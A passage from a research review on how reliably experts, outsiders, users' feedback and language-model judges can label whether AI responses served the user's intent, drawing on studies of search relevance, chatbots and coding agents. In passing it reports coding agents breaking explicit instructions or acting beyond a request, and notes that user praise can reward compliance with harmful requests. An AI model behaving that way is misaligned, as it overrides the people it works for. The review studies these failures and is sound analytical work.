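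The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as a ceiling, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR would report 34 / 68, or 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rates were about 35 percentage points below their test scores before this adjustment and about 24 points below after it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

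Some rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many worked but were verbose or ignored the project's coding standards. These last rejections show why a label must specify whose intent it records. The person who reported a crash may be happy with any patch that stops it, while the maintainer has to keep working with the code afterward. Developers who use a coding agent on their own project are usually both the requester and the maintainer.

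The size of the gap depends on the study's conditions. The models had one attempt each, whereas a developer in a live session can complain and get a revision. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. METR also assumed maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check, maintainers accepted failing patches on only one of 27 issues. That result is hard to reconcile with the number of unfair tests Aggarwal and Hu found, although METR's sample wasn't random and maintainers apply a stricter standard than a loosened test does.

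The 68% figure is a reason for caution about expert labels in general. Someone with authority over the project had already approved all of those human patches, yet maintainers rejected about a third of them on a second look. Standards may have changed in the meantime. The maintainers also rated most of the patches as nearly ready to merge, and a yes-or-no label doesn't show how close those decisions were.

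### Do experts agree more than hired annotators?

The gap between the 70.8% agreement among professionals in GDPval and the 73% that Stiennon and colleagues found for hired annotators is not evidence that professionals agree less. Both figures come from comparisons, but the professionals judged hours of professional work and could declare ties, while the hired annotators judged short summaries. A fair test needs both groups to answer the same question about the same items, without discussing their answers first.

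Two studies of emotional support come close to a direct comparison of expert and lay labels. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, gave three experts and a varying number of crowdworkers the same 21 questions across 200 conversations. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had two clinically trained raters and 94 members of the public judge whether AI replies to people's posts about their problems soothed the person, reframed the situation, or endorsed the person's own view of it. By contrast, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compares agreement among crowdworkers with agreement among experts who had already reconciled their differences.

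| Study | Experts | Non-experts | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Median kappa 0.58 with each other | Median kappa 0.33 with the experts | Doesn't measure non-experts against each other |
| Chi and colleagues | Kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 for the three behaviors | 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 on a related statistic | Non-experts used an adapted rubric |
| *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* | Kappa 0.85 | Kappa 0.07 | Experts had reconciled their answers |

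(Kumar and colleagues' discussion gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but the values in their results have a median of 0.33.)

The gap in Chi and colleagues' study is probably too large for the rubric alone to explain, so experts seem to agree more about emotional support. But their advantage depends on the question. Kumar and colleagues' experts had a median kappa of 0.77 on how much practical advice a reply gave, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experience. The researchers suggest that agreement falls when annotators must judge intentions, which a transcript doesn't show.

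HealthBench, GDPval and SWE-bench Verified cover health advice, professional work and code, but only experts labelled their items, so they don't allow a fair comparison between experts and non-experts. The MultiPref dataset is better suited to this. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers compared each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs of responses. Calculating agreement separately for the two groups would show whether expertise makes labels more consistent on general requests.

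### Professional norms and what the user wanted

Experts may agree with each other more often simply because they learned the same rules, and they may apply those rules even when the user wanted something else. For instance, a patient who has decided against a treatment may ask how to manage without it, and a physician might mark any response as a failure if it doesn't recommend the treatment.

Experts' criteria closely follow professional rules. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, checked the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark. Official guidelines directly supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria (89%) and contradicted 28. Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had sought support. On six of nine questions, crowdworkers agreed with these support-seekers more than experts did, with median kappas of 0.33 for crowdworkers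 and 0.11 for experts. The researchers caution that support-seekers and crowdworkers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar without any shared insight.

Defenders of expert labels can reply that experts write down what users would want if they thought it over. Chi and colleagues' results give this some support. Non-experts, by majority vote, identified only 60% of the instances in which both clinicians saw a reply endorsing the person's own view of events. Non-experts also rated friend-style and therapist-style replies as about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies endorsed that view more often. Someone who wants to repair a relationship might, on reflection, prefer a reply that questioned their account. But the raters had not written the posts, and the study did not follow what happened to anyone afterward, so it does not show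 whether the users would have cared about what clinicians noticed and others missed.

The reply is more convincing when a criterion specifies how the model should handle missing information. For the coffee question, a physician can require the response to ask about blood pressure or cover both cases, and most users would probably accept that, whatever their health. The reply is less convincing for the patient who has declined treatment, because the physician and the patient may disagree about the goal itself. Developers could measure how often such disagreements occur by showing experts' criteria to the people who made the requests and letting them strike out any they reject.

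## How well outsiders reproduce the user's own verdict

The direct test of a third-party label is to compare it with the verdict of the person who made the request. If outsiders can tell what a user wanted, the two should match, apart from careless mistakes. Search researchers ran this test long before anyone labelled chatbot responses. Search queries are often only a few words long, and someone other than the searcher usually judges which results were relevant.

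### Relevance judgments in web search

In *Relevance assessment* (2008), Bailey, Craswell and colleagues compared three kinds of judge. "Gold" judges had written the search topics and were experts in the task. "Silver" judges were experts who had not written the topics, and "bronze" judges were neither experts nor topic writers. Comparing gold with silver separates the effect of knowing what the searcher meant from the effect of knowing the subject. Agreement among the three groups was low, and search systems' scores and rankings shifted slightly but consistently depending on which group's judgments the researchers used. They concluded that bronze judges might not be able to replace gold ones.

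Chouldechova and Mease, in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, asked judges to supply queries from their own recent searches. Sakai, Tao and colleagues report in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* that the query owners were more reliable than other people at choosing the better of two pages of results.

Sakai and colleagues also published a larger comparison of their own in 2023. The seven researchers wrote 50 topics that reflected their own interests and judged 10,333 pairs of topic and web page. Students in Japan and professional labellers in China then judged the same pairs, given the query and a description of what the writer wanted. For "Timnit Gebru Google", for example, they read that the writer wanted details of Google's firing of Gebru. The topic writers judged 31% of the pages relevant, compared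 with 36% for the professionals and 46% for the students. The students must therefore have accepted at least 1,570 pages that the writers rejected.

Such disagreements often have little effect on which search system ranks higher, because many of them cancel out or affect all systems alike. Suppose that system A fails 100 of 1,000 users and system B fails 200. Outsiders catch 60% of the failures and wrongly fail 5% of the good responses. They will then count 105 failures for A and 160 for B, which is the right order, even though 45 of A's 105 are good responses. But if outsiders catch only 20% of B's failures because those are harder to see, they will count 80 failures for B and wrongly prefer it. Disagreements matter more for a monitor than for a ranking, because the monitor's developer needs to know which individual responses failed.

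Rankings also become less useful as systems improve. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), two new annotators per topic re-judged a 2019 search collection. They agreed little with the original judges, but the ranking of systems stayed stable. When the researchers scored the annotators as if they were search systems, the best systems did about as well as the annotators, so the labels could no longer distinguish between them. Both the original judges and the new annotators were probably outsiders, since Sakai and colleagues point out that judges in this series of evaluations did not write the queries.

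### Searchers' own labels at Bing

*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger set of first-party labels. Microsoft employees and contractors, and members of the public, marked results from their own real Bing searches as good, neutral or bad. This produced about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. The researchers then measured how often different outsiders preferred the same result as the searcher.

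"Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences" reports accuracy only relative to Bing's typical crowdworkers. Bing's best crowdworkers, who had more training and closer supervision, were 19% more accurate, employees 24% and the language model GPT-4 28%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the typical crowdworkers matched the searcher on at most 78% of pairs (1 / 1.28), or at most 72% if the figures are percentage points.

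GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the conditions favored it. Thomas and colleagues had chosen its prompt based on how well the resulting labels matched searchers' labels, and each query came with a description of what the searcher needed. They expect labels to be less accurate for ordinary queries, which have no such description.

Thomas and colleagues also tested how much a description helps, using an older collection whose judges had written the topics themselves. GPT-4 labelled 3,000 pairs of query and document using different versions of a prompt. Adding the topic writer's account of which documents should count raised kappa by an average of only 0.06, whereas asking the model to rate topic and trustworthiness separately raised it by 0.21. The best version reached 0.64. The researchers cite a study of 120 documents from the same collection in which kappa with the original judges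 was 0.24 to 0.52 for crowdworkers and 0.58 for people working in a laboratory.

Thomas and colleagues also give an example of a misunderstanding that a whole pool of annotators can share. A person may type a query to reach a particular website, and annotators who don't realize this won't give the system credit for finding it.

### Careless mistakes and missing information

Outsiders can get a label wrong even when they have been told exactly what the requester wants. *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) studied this in mock lawsuits, where reviewers had to find the documents that matched seven legal requests. A senior lawyer wrote guidelines for each request. Teams testing their own search methods on the same documents could appeal the reviewers' labels, and the lawyer settled the appeals.

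The lawyer reversed 29% of the reviewers' decisions that a document matched a request (1,552 of 5,386) and 2.6% of their decisions that one did not (1,100 of 41,913). If the final labels are correct, the reviewers found 78% of the matching documents, and kappa between their labels and the final ones was about 0.71. Both figures are probably too high, because labels that nobody appealed counted as correct.

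The reversal rate varied greatly by topic. The lawyer overturned 2.5% of the matches for a request about fantasy football but 60% for one about "prepay transactions", a kind of commodity deal.

Grossman and Cormack re-read a random sample of the reversed labels and judged that over 90% concerned documents with a clear right answer. They had both helped run the evaluation, so an independent reading would be stronger evidence. Still, most of these disagreements seem to have been plain mistakes. Training, checking and majority votes can reduce such mistakes, but not those caused by missing information.

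### Users and outsiders in conversational search

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) compares users' and outsiders' ratings of whole conversations rather than single queries. Fifty-one university students and staff brought their own questions to 25 people who acted as an AI system and looked up the answers online. Over 45 days in late 2021 and early 2022, they produced 1,131 usable dialogues, and users rated their satisfaction with each from 0 to 4. Groups of three outsiders then read dialogues and rated them on the same scale, trying to put themselves in the user's place.

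When all three outsiders gave a dialogue the same rating, the user had given that rating 62% of the time. When only two agreed, the user's rating matched the pair's in 48% of cases, the dissenter's in 37% and neither in 15%. Much of the mismatch was between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied". Merging those two grades raised agreement with the user to 91% for unanimous outsiders and 68% for majorities, though the 91% may be inflated if most dialogues were satisfactory.

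Chu and colleagues also report a 33% match with the user, or 62% with the top grades merged. Given the results above, these figures are too low to cover all the dialogues, so they probably cover only those on which the outsiders had at first disagreed. The outsiders revised their ratings of disputed dialogues twice and then discussed them, which raised their kappa with each other from −0.13 to 0.96, but their match with the user never rose above 38%.

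Users were much more consistent with their own verdicts than outsiders were. Chu and colleagues took pairs of dialogues by the same user, one satisfactory and one not, and tried to predict which was the satisfactory one. Predictions based on outsiders' overall ratings were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on the user's own ratings of the individual replies were right 86% to 88% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. Random rating by users therefore can't explain the outsiders' errors.

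In 33 dialogues, the user and the outsiders differed by at least two points. The user gave the lower rating in 29 of them, for these reasons:

| User's reason for the low rating | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| Replies too short to be useful | 8 |
| Replies too long | 3 |
| Replies barely relevant to the need | 2 |
| Replies one-sided | 2 |
| Replies too slow | 2 |
| Aggressive tone, outdated information, poor organization or no clarifying question | 1 each |
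| No reason given | 8 |

It is hard for an outside reader to judge whether a reply is too short, because that depends on how much the user needed to know. If outsiders are usually more lenient than users, they will miss failures more often than they mark failures that didn't occur. But part of the imbalance may come from the scale. When most ratings are near the top, a two-point gap can arise only if someone gives a low rating, and one user's rating is more likely to be low than the combined rating of three outsiders.

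Some of the complaints, such as slowness and tone, are about satisfaction rather than intent, because a slow reply may still give the user exactly what they asked for. The dialogues also predate modern chatbots, and the "AI system" was a person, so they are better evidence about how well outsiders reproduce the user's verdict than about how often current assistants fail.

### Users and outsiders with social chatbots

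*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) used conversations with four real chatbots, all from 2020 or 2021 and now outdated. In these 1,920 existing dialogues, people had acted out an assigned emotional situation and then rated the chatbot. Svikhnushina and Pu recruited crowdworkers to read the dialogues and rate them in the same way, with three ratings per task.

The outsiders barely agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11 for overall quality. Their ratings of individual dialogues had a correlation of 0.32 with the users' ratings, accounting for only about 10% of the variation. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each system, the correlation rose to 0.97. As in web search, outsiders were far better at comparing systems than at judging single cases. Users also rated the chatbots differently in happy and unhappy situations, but the outsiders' ratings showed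 no significant effect of situation.

GPT-4 agreed more closely with the users, with a correlation of 0.58 on individual dialogues. However, the users were role-playing, so they had no real need for the chatbot to meet. In the 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues, the support-seekers described real troubles, and human outsiders again agreed with them only weakly.

### Authors and readers of emotional posts

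Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people in the United States to submit their own social media posts and select the emotions in them from a list of 27, plus "neutral". Six other people labelled each of the 729 posts. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 also labelled the posts.

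Li and colleagues compared the majority vote of the people, and that of the models, with the author's labels. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 across emotions. The table shows average precision (the share of the emotions outsiders selected that the author also selected), recall (the share of the author's emotions that outsiders selected) and F1, which combines the two.

| Outsiders | Precision | Recall | F1 |
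|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models beat the human outsiders on most emotions, though people similar to the author did as well or better on grief, sadness and curiosity. The models did better because they found more of the emotions that authors reported (higher recall), but the emotions they selected were no more likely to be right. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race helped only slightly.

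Outsiders did well when a post expressed its emotion explicitly, with words such as "happy" or "thank you", but badly when the wording gave few clues. For example, one user introduced a pet dove in two short sentences and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism.

Inferring emotion is similar to inferring intent, in that an outsider must judge what is in another person's mind from a short text. But someone who writes a prompt is trying to get a result and has a reason to explain what they want, whereas a person posting about a dove may not care whether strangers can name their feelings. Intent may therefore be easier to infer. An intent-fidelity label also requires the annotator to decide whether the response delivered what the user wanted. Because of these differences, kappas from this study can't be carried over to intent-fidelity labeling.

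### What users get wrong

All these comparisons treat the user's own verdict as the standard. Users know best what they wanted, but they can still be wrong about whether they got it.

After the experiment, Sakai and colleagues rechecked pages that they had rejected as topic writers but outsiders had accepted, and decided that almost half were relevant. Counting every such disagreement as an outsider's mistake would have roughly doubled the number of pages that outsiders appeared to accept wrongly. The researchers knew that outsiders had accepted these pages, which may have made them more generous the second time. They are also specialists in judging relevance, so ordinary users may overlook at least as many relevant pages.

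Users often ask an AI a question because they lack the knowledge to check the answer. A user with undiagnosed hypertension might approve the antioxidant answer to the coffee question and never learn that it was bad advice for them. A developer may accept a code change that works today and find next month that it broke something else. The problem is milder in search, though Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that attractive captions and unreliable pages can sway searchers.

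Users may also revise what they want once they see an answer. Chu and colleagues had a separate category for needs inspired by a reply, such as wanting to know where to buy a book the system has just recommended. Suppose a user wants a one-paragraph summary, receives two pages and finds the detail useful. Afterward, the user would label the response a success, although it ignored the original request. A user might also label a good answer a failure because it made them realize they had asked the wrong question.

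Asking users to write down their purpose before they see the response would preserve their original intent, though they may leave out requirements they notice only when a response violates them. A developer could therefore collect separate verdicts on whether the response served the stated purpose and whether it was useful in the end.

A user may also rate a pleasing response above a useful one. In one of Chu and colleagues' 33 dialogues, the user criticized the same faults as the outsiders but still gave a high rating. Kumar and colleagues raised a similar concern about politeness among support-seekers. Users are more likely to do this when asked how satisfied they are than when asked whether the response did what they needed. The comparisons in this section don't measure how often users rate AI assistants this way, or how often they miss errors and change their minds.

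Given these weaknesses, users and outsiders should share the work. The user is the authority on the goal, while an expert may be better at finding errors in the response. Sakai and colleagues recommend employing motivated outsiders alongside topic writers, if the budget allows, so that each group can catch what the other misses. The appeals in Grossman and Cormack's study suggest a way to do this cheaply. Outsiders could label everything, and users could rule only on the disputed cases, after reading the expert's objections. This would miss any failure that nobody disputes, so users would also need to check a random sample of the undisputed labels.

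## Labels inferred from what users do

Users rarely label responses, so developers also infer labels from logs of what users did next. A user may press a like or dislike button, send a follow-up message that repeats the request or complains, or later keep or discard the work. A button press is a first-party label. The other actions are only indirect evidence of the user's judgment, so developers have to use a rule, a model or another person to interpret them, which makes the resulting labels third-party.

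### How often users react

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A language model then classified the sentiment of their follow-up messages and found praise or annoyance in about 8% of turns, mostly annoyance. Its labels matched those of two researchers on 75% of a small sample. The model had at first mistaken pasted error messages for complaints, so the researchers separated these from what the developers had written. Nam and colleagues caution that sentiment reflects the developer's perception, not whether the answer was correct.

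In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found even fewer button presses in the logs of a widely used Chinese AI assistant. They searched 40,000 conversations for six signs of dissatisfaction.

| Sign | How the researchers detected it | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request | Wording very similar to the previous request | 10,337 |
| Rephrased request | Wording very similar to the previous request | 4,773 |
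| Skimming | Next message sent soon after the response | 756 |
| Complaint | Fixed patterns of words | 199 |
| Dismissal | Fixed patterns of words | 187 |
| Dislike | Button | 65 |

A language model checked the follow-up messages that these rules picked out. Repeated and rephrased requests outnumbered dislikes by 232 to 1, but they are weaker evidence, because someone who asks twice for a cat's name may want more names. Hong and colleagues point out a similar problem with sharing, since a user may share a response because it was good or to complain about it.

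Their rule for skimming compares the time before the user's next message with the length of the response. It flags a response if both of these are true:

t / L < 0.15 and t < 30 seconds

Here t is the time in seconds and L is the length of the response. The researchers measure response lengths in characters elsewhere. If L is also in characters, a 100-character response counts as skimmed when the user writes back within 15 seconds. The first condition's limit reaches 30 seconds at 200 characters, so only the second condition matters for longer responses. Responses in the benchmark's test set average about 750 to 840 characters, so for a typical response the rule is just a 30-second limit.

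The researchers chose these limits by looking at cases where users skimmed a response and then explicitly disliked it. This shows that dissatisfied users sometimes reply quickly, but satisfied users may too, for example when the first sentence answers their question.

### How well models predict users' feedback

To test whether models can predict these reactions, Hong and colleagues assembled 1,000 exchanges with positive feedback and 1,000 with negative feedback. One model had proposed candidate failures from the logs and another had scored them for credibility and other qualities, so the test set leaves out cases that a model rated unconvincing. Twenty-six language models then read each conversation and predicted whether the user was satisfied. The table shows four of them and a judge that the researchers trained on users' feedback.

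| Judge | Correct overall | Good cases recognized | Bad cases recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| Hunyuan 3 Preview | 64.3% | 95.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Trained judge | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score of the 26 models, but it missed more than a third of the bad cases. All 26 recognized good cases more often than bad ones. The researchers suggest that models are more used to spotting factual errors than problems with the user's experience. Only 11% of the bad cases were mainly about factual errors, while 34% were about responses that were too long or repetitive. Some of those responses may still have served the user's intent.

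The trained judge is a Hunyuan 3 model trained on about 17,000 exchanges with explicit feedback, roughly half positive and half negative. The training data came from May 2026 and the test data from January to March. Training seems to have helped a great deal with bad cases, since the untrained preview version of Hunyuan 3 recognized only 33.1% of them. But the judge learned from people who press feedback buttons, and they may not react like other users.

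The trained judge's lead also depends on half the test responses being failures. If only 50 of 1,000 responses failed and both judges kept the same error rates, the trained judge would catch 36 failures and wrongly fail 170 good responses, while Claude Opus 4.7 would catch 31 and wrongly fail 104. The trained judge would catch five more failures but wrongly fail 66 more good responses.

People found the task hard too. Three experts with customer service experience each judged 50 exchanges. They were right on 66% to 74% of them and recognized 72% to 76% of the bad cases. Samples of 50 are too small to rank the experts against the models, but the experts' mistakes suggest that some exchanges don't contain enough information to tell how the user felt.

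When the researchers told five models to infer the missing information (the user's likely knowledge, goal and emotional state) before judging, accuracy rose by an average of only 4.5 percentage points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or supplying examples gave less consistent results.

### Rating scales against a yes-or-no verdict

Hong and colleagues also tested whether a finer scale would make models' judgments match users' feedback more closely. Adding a "neutral" option lowered accuracy because many models used it for difficult bad cases. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 rating scales with four to seven points, as well as rubrics from three existing benchmarks that score several qualities separately.

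| Format | Bad cases recognized |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 55.7% to 65.1% |
| Rating scale | 42.6% to 59.4% |
| Multi-part rubric | 20.0% to 42.4% |

Rating scales also produced many ties. On 30 pairs of responses, rating each response separately from 1 to 4 agreed with the trained judge's preference only 13.3% of the time, largely because 60% of the pairs received identical ratings. Comparing the two responses directly raised agreement to 46.7%.

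A yes-or-no verdict has an advantage here because the feedback it has to predict is also binary, either like or dislike. Ratings first need a cut-off to turn them into likes and dislikes, and a stricter cut-off would catch more bad cases but also fail more good ones. The researchers say the result doesn't mean that user experience is itself binary.

### When a trained judge replaces the user

The rest of the benchmark uses the trained judge's ratings in place of user feedback. Hong and colleagues had the 26 models write new responses to 4,900 requests where the original response had drawn negative feedback. They used their own judge because commercial models gave very different scores and often favored models from their own family. According to the judge, the best model satisfied 57.1% of users. When the models had to reply to 500 users who had just complained, the best one satisfied only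 12.8%.

Five experts compared 30 pairs of responses, each containing one the judge had rated good and one it had rated bad, and preferred the "good" one 83.3% of the time. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and excludes pairs the judge rated the same.

The 12.8% figure is harder to interpret. In the test set of 2,000 exchanges, the trained judge passed 27.6% of bad responses. If it made that mistake equally often with complaints, it would have passed about 28% of the replies even if all of them had failed. Its error rates must therefore differ for complaints, so a developer can't assume that a judge's accuracy on one kind of exchange applies to another.

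### Counting a failure only when the developer objects

Work with coding agents leaves more evidence, because developers often spend many turns correcting the agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories and counted a failure only if the developer visibly objected to or corrected something the agent had done.

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and extracted 29,896 possible failures, each with quotations from the log. It then checked whether the quotations supported each claim, and kept 16,118, or 54%. About 42% of the rejected cases mostly faulted the agent for something the developer hadn't objected to. The other 58% relied on things missing from the log, such as whether the agent had edited a file outside the visible chat.

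Two experts checked 200 of the cases that passed this evidence filter and judged 93% to be genuine. A looser filter without detailed definitions of invalid cases kept more, but 27 of 30 newly accepted cases were false positives. Annotators gave the extraction an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness on 30 full sessions. That score covers only visible objections, so it doesn't show how many failures the developers left unmentioned.

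The experts agreed less about the details of a failure. On 100 cases, they chose the same cause 65% of the time and the same severity 71%, compared with 92% agreement on whether the log showed that the problem had been resolved. Tang and colleagues reported percent agreement rather than kappa because some categories were much more common than others. Logs often don't show why something went wrong, and the model labelled the cause of 27% of all failures as impossible to determine.

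The severity labels need particular caution. The model classified 90.5% of failures as causing only wasted effort or lost trust, but it matched the experts' agreed severity labels on just 64 of the 100 cases. If that sample was typical, the model put about 90 of the cases in the effort-or-trust category, and the experts must have placed at least 26 of them elsewhere. The true share is therefore probably well below 90.5%, although the experts may have labeled some of those cases "no damage" or "unobservable" rather than something worse.

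The agents broke an explicit instruction in 38% of the failures and misread the developer's intent in 27%. In 44% of the misreadings, the request was underspecified. These figures reflect what developers complain about, and Tang and colleagues explain that a developer is likely to object when an agent ignores an instruction but may fix a small bug in the editor without mentioning it.

### Code that developers keep or discard

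Silent corrections can still show up in the finished work. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 18,000 coding-agent sessions and linked them to commits, the changes that developers save to a project's history. In the sessions where they could match the code clearly, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote survived into commits, and developers deleted another 29.8%. In the first release of the data, in April 2026, only 44.3% survived. The increase may reflect better agents, but the collection also grew from 205 to 707 repositories and its mix of agents changed.

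Keeping code doesn't prove that it served the developer. When agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agents' lines survived, compared with 55.9% when developers and agents shared the writing. Yet an automated scanner found about three times as many new security problems per line in the almost entirely agent-written commits. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the higher survival rate may reflect less scrutiny.

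Discarding code doesn't prove failure either, since a developer might ask for a quick experiment, learn what they needed and delete it. The researchers checked 100 deletions and found that 92 of the deleted passages didn't reappear in the commit in any form. This confirms that developers dropped the code, but doesn't show whether it had met their needs.

The worst sessions may be missing from the collection, because a developer who abandons everything an agent produced may make no commit, and without a commit there is no log. A model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions deserving a zero made up 20% of all sessions, the average would fall to 58.6.

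In the same data, developers pushed back in follow-up messages after about 46% of prompts, although 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 for success. A session can succeed after many corrections, so a label for one response may rightly differ from the label for the whole session.

The definition of an objection matters even more. Tang and colleagues found about five failures per 100 turns in sessions that developers ran from the command line. Most of those sessions came from the first release of SWE-chat, in which the reported rate of pushback was 41% of turns. Part of the gap arises because one failure can provoke several objections and the evidence filter was strict. But Baumann and colleagues also counted changes of direction as pushback, which may be unrelated to any earlier failure.

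### Silence recorded as success

A developer who uses complaints as labels has to decide what to do with conversations that contain none. The easiest choice is to record them as successes, but this mislabels every unreported failure.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to estimate how many failures this would hide. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 62,557 of them:

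| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible: the user openly signaled a problem | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| Invisible: no open signal from the user | 49,368 | 79% |

If these labels are right, a rule that equates silence with success would catch at most 21% of failures. It would also record 86,811 conversations as successes, 57% of them wrongly. A monitor that correctly flagged a silent failure would appear to have raised a false alarm.

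However, the 79% figure is uncertain because models supplied the labels, and the published agreement rates compare two models with each other. Kappa for failure type was 0.84 when both models worked from the same summary of each conversation, but only 0.62 when each read the full conversation. Sharing a summary could hide differences in how the models would interpret the original conversation.

Many users also had little opportunity to object in the log, since 63% of the conversations contained only one user message. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. The most common kind of invisible failure was the "walkaway", where the conversation ended abruptly without explanation. Satisfied users also leave without comment, so a model that gives too much weight to an abrupt ending would label successes as failures.

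Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models fail less by having four of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible. No user saw the new answers, so this part of the study can't show whether people now complain more often.

Even if the true share of failures that are invisible is closer to half, users' silence is too unreliable to serve as a label for success. Silence also varies by subject, and visible failures were especially common in software development, where users can test an answer and may know enough to challenge it.

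Users who do complain often give up soon afterward. In Hong and colleagues' sample of 2,000 complaints, over 83% of the conversations ended immediately after a poor attempt to fix the problem. A developer who looked only at the last message would find no objection to that attempt.

It is safer to treat conversations without complaints as unlabelled. The developer can then ask users from a random sample of these conversations whether the response did what they needed, to estimate how many failures the complaints miss. The estimate would still depend on who answered, and it would leave out errors that users hadn't noticed.

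### Repair messages and changes of mind

A repair message is a follow-up in which the user tries to correct a misunderstanding. In it, the user can explain what they meant by the earlier request.

Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked an agent whether they could "paginate" a list. The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled. The developer then asked how to get to the next page, which suggests they had wanted page controls from the start. In another session, a developer asked why a slide was "showing landscape", and the agent treated the question as a request for a change and altered the slide's shape. The developer replied that the whole presentation should be in landscape.

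An annotator can turn a repair message into a label by using it to write down what the user originally wanted, then judging the first response against that purpose. Judging separately whether the response followed the literal words would show whether the problem lay in the unstated part of the request. It would help if a second annotator made both judgments without seeing the repair message, because an angry complaint might lead them to fail a response that met the written purpose.

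A later message can be used to label the first response only if it describes what the user wanted at the time of the first request. Baumann and colleagues describe a developer who asked an agent to hide a command and later decided to remove it entirely. The first response may have served the original intent well. Their instructions for labelling pushback nevertheless use the category "correction" both for "I said X not Y", which is evidence of an earlier failure, and for "on second thought, skip the tests", which suggests a new decision.

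A separate set of labels in the same study distinguishes users who change their goal from those who keep it but correct how the agent pursues it. A model labeled users as changing their goal in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of other sessions. But even when the goal stays the same, a correction may express a preference that the user formed only after seeing the result.

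Sometimes an annotator can't tell from the log whether a response matched the user's intent. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. If the user was vegan all along, a recipe with cheese failed them, even though the model couldn't have known. If they have just remembered that a vegan friend is coming to dinner, the first recipe matched what they intended when they asked. An annotator should mark such a case as unclear unless the user can say which it was.

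Systems for sorting follow-up messages can at least separate repairs from ordinary next steps. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, by Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, introduced a system for classifying how people and models establish mutual understanding. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, by Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), used categories such as rephrasing, pointing out an error and asking for clarification. Two of the three researchers labelled about 54 conversations, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback but 0.60 on what kind it was.

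### Training on inferred feedback

Liu and colleagues found that feedback was informative about users but unreliable for training. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two sets of replacements for responses that had drawn negative feedback. For one set it was given the user's objection, and for the other only the original request. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set. The results below use conversations from WildChat, which Potts and Sudhof also studied. Higher scores are better.

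| Test | Model | Trained without the objection | Trained with the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (short questions) | Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench (short questions) | Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench (longer, harder requests) | Vicuna | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildBench (longer, harder requests) | Mistral | 51.66 | 31.80 |

The researchers suggest that WildBench has more requests with clear and complete instructions. A model that has learned to add what past users left unsaid may follow such instructions less closely.

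Some positive feedback came from users who praised a model for going along with a harmful request or encouraged it to go further. That praise is accurate as an intent-fidelity label, because the response gave the user what they wanted. But a developer who trained on it without a separate check for harm would reward the model for complying with harmful requests.

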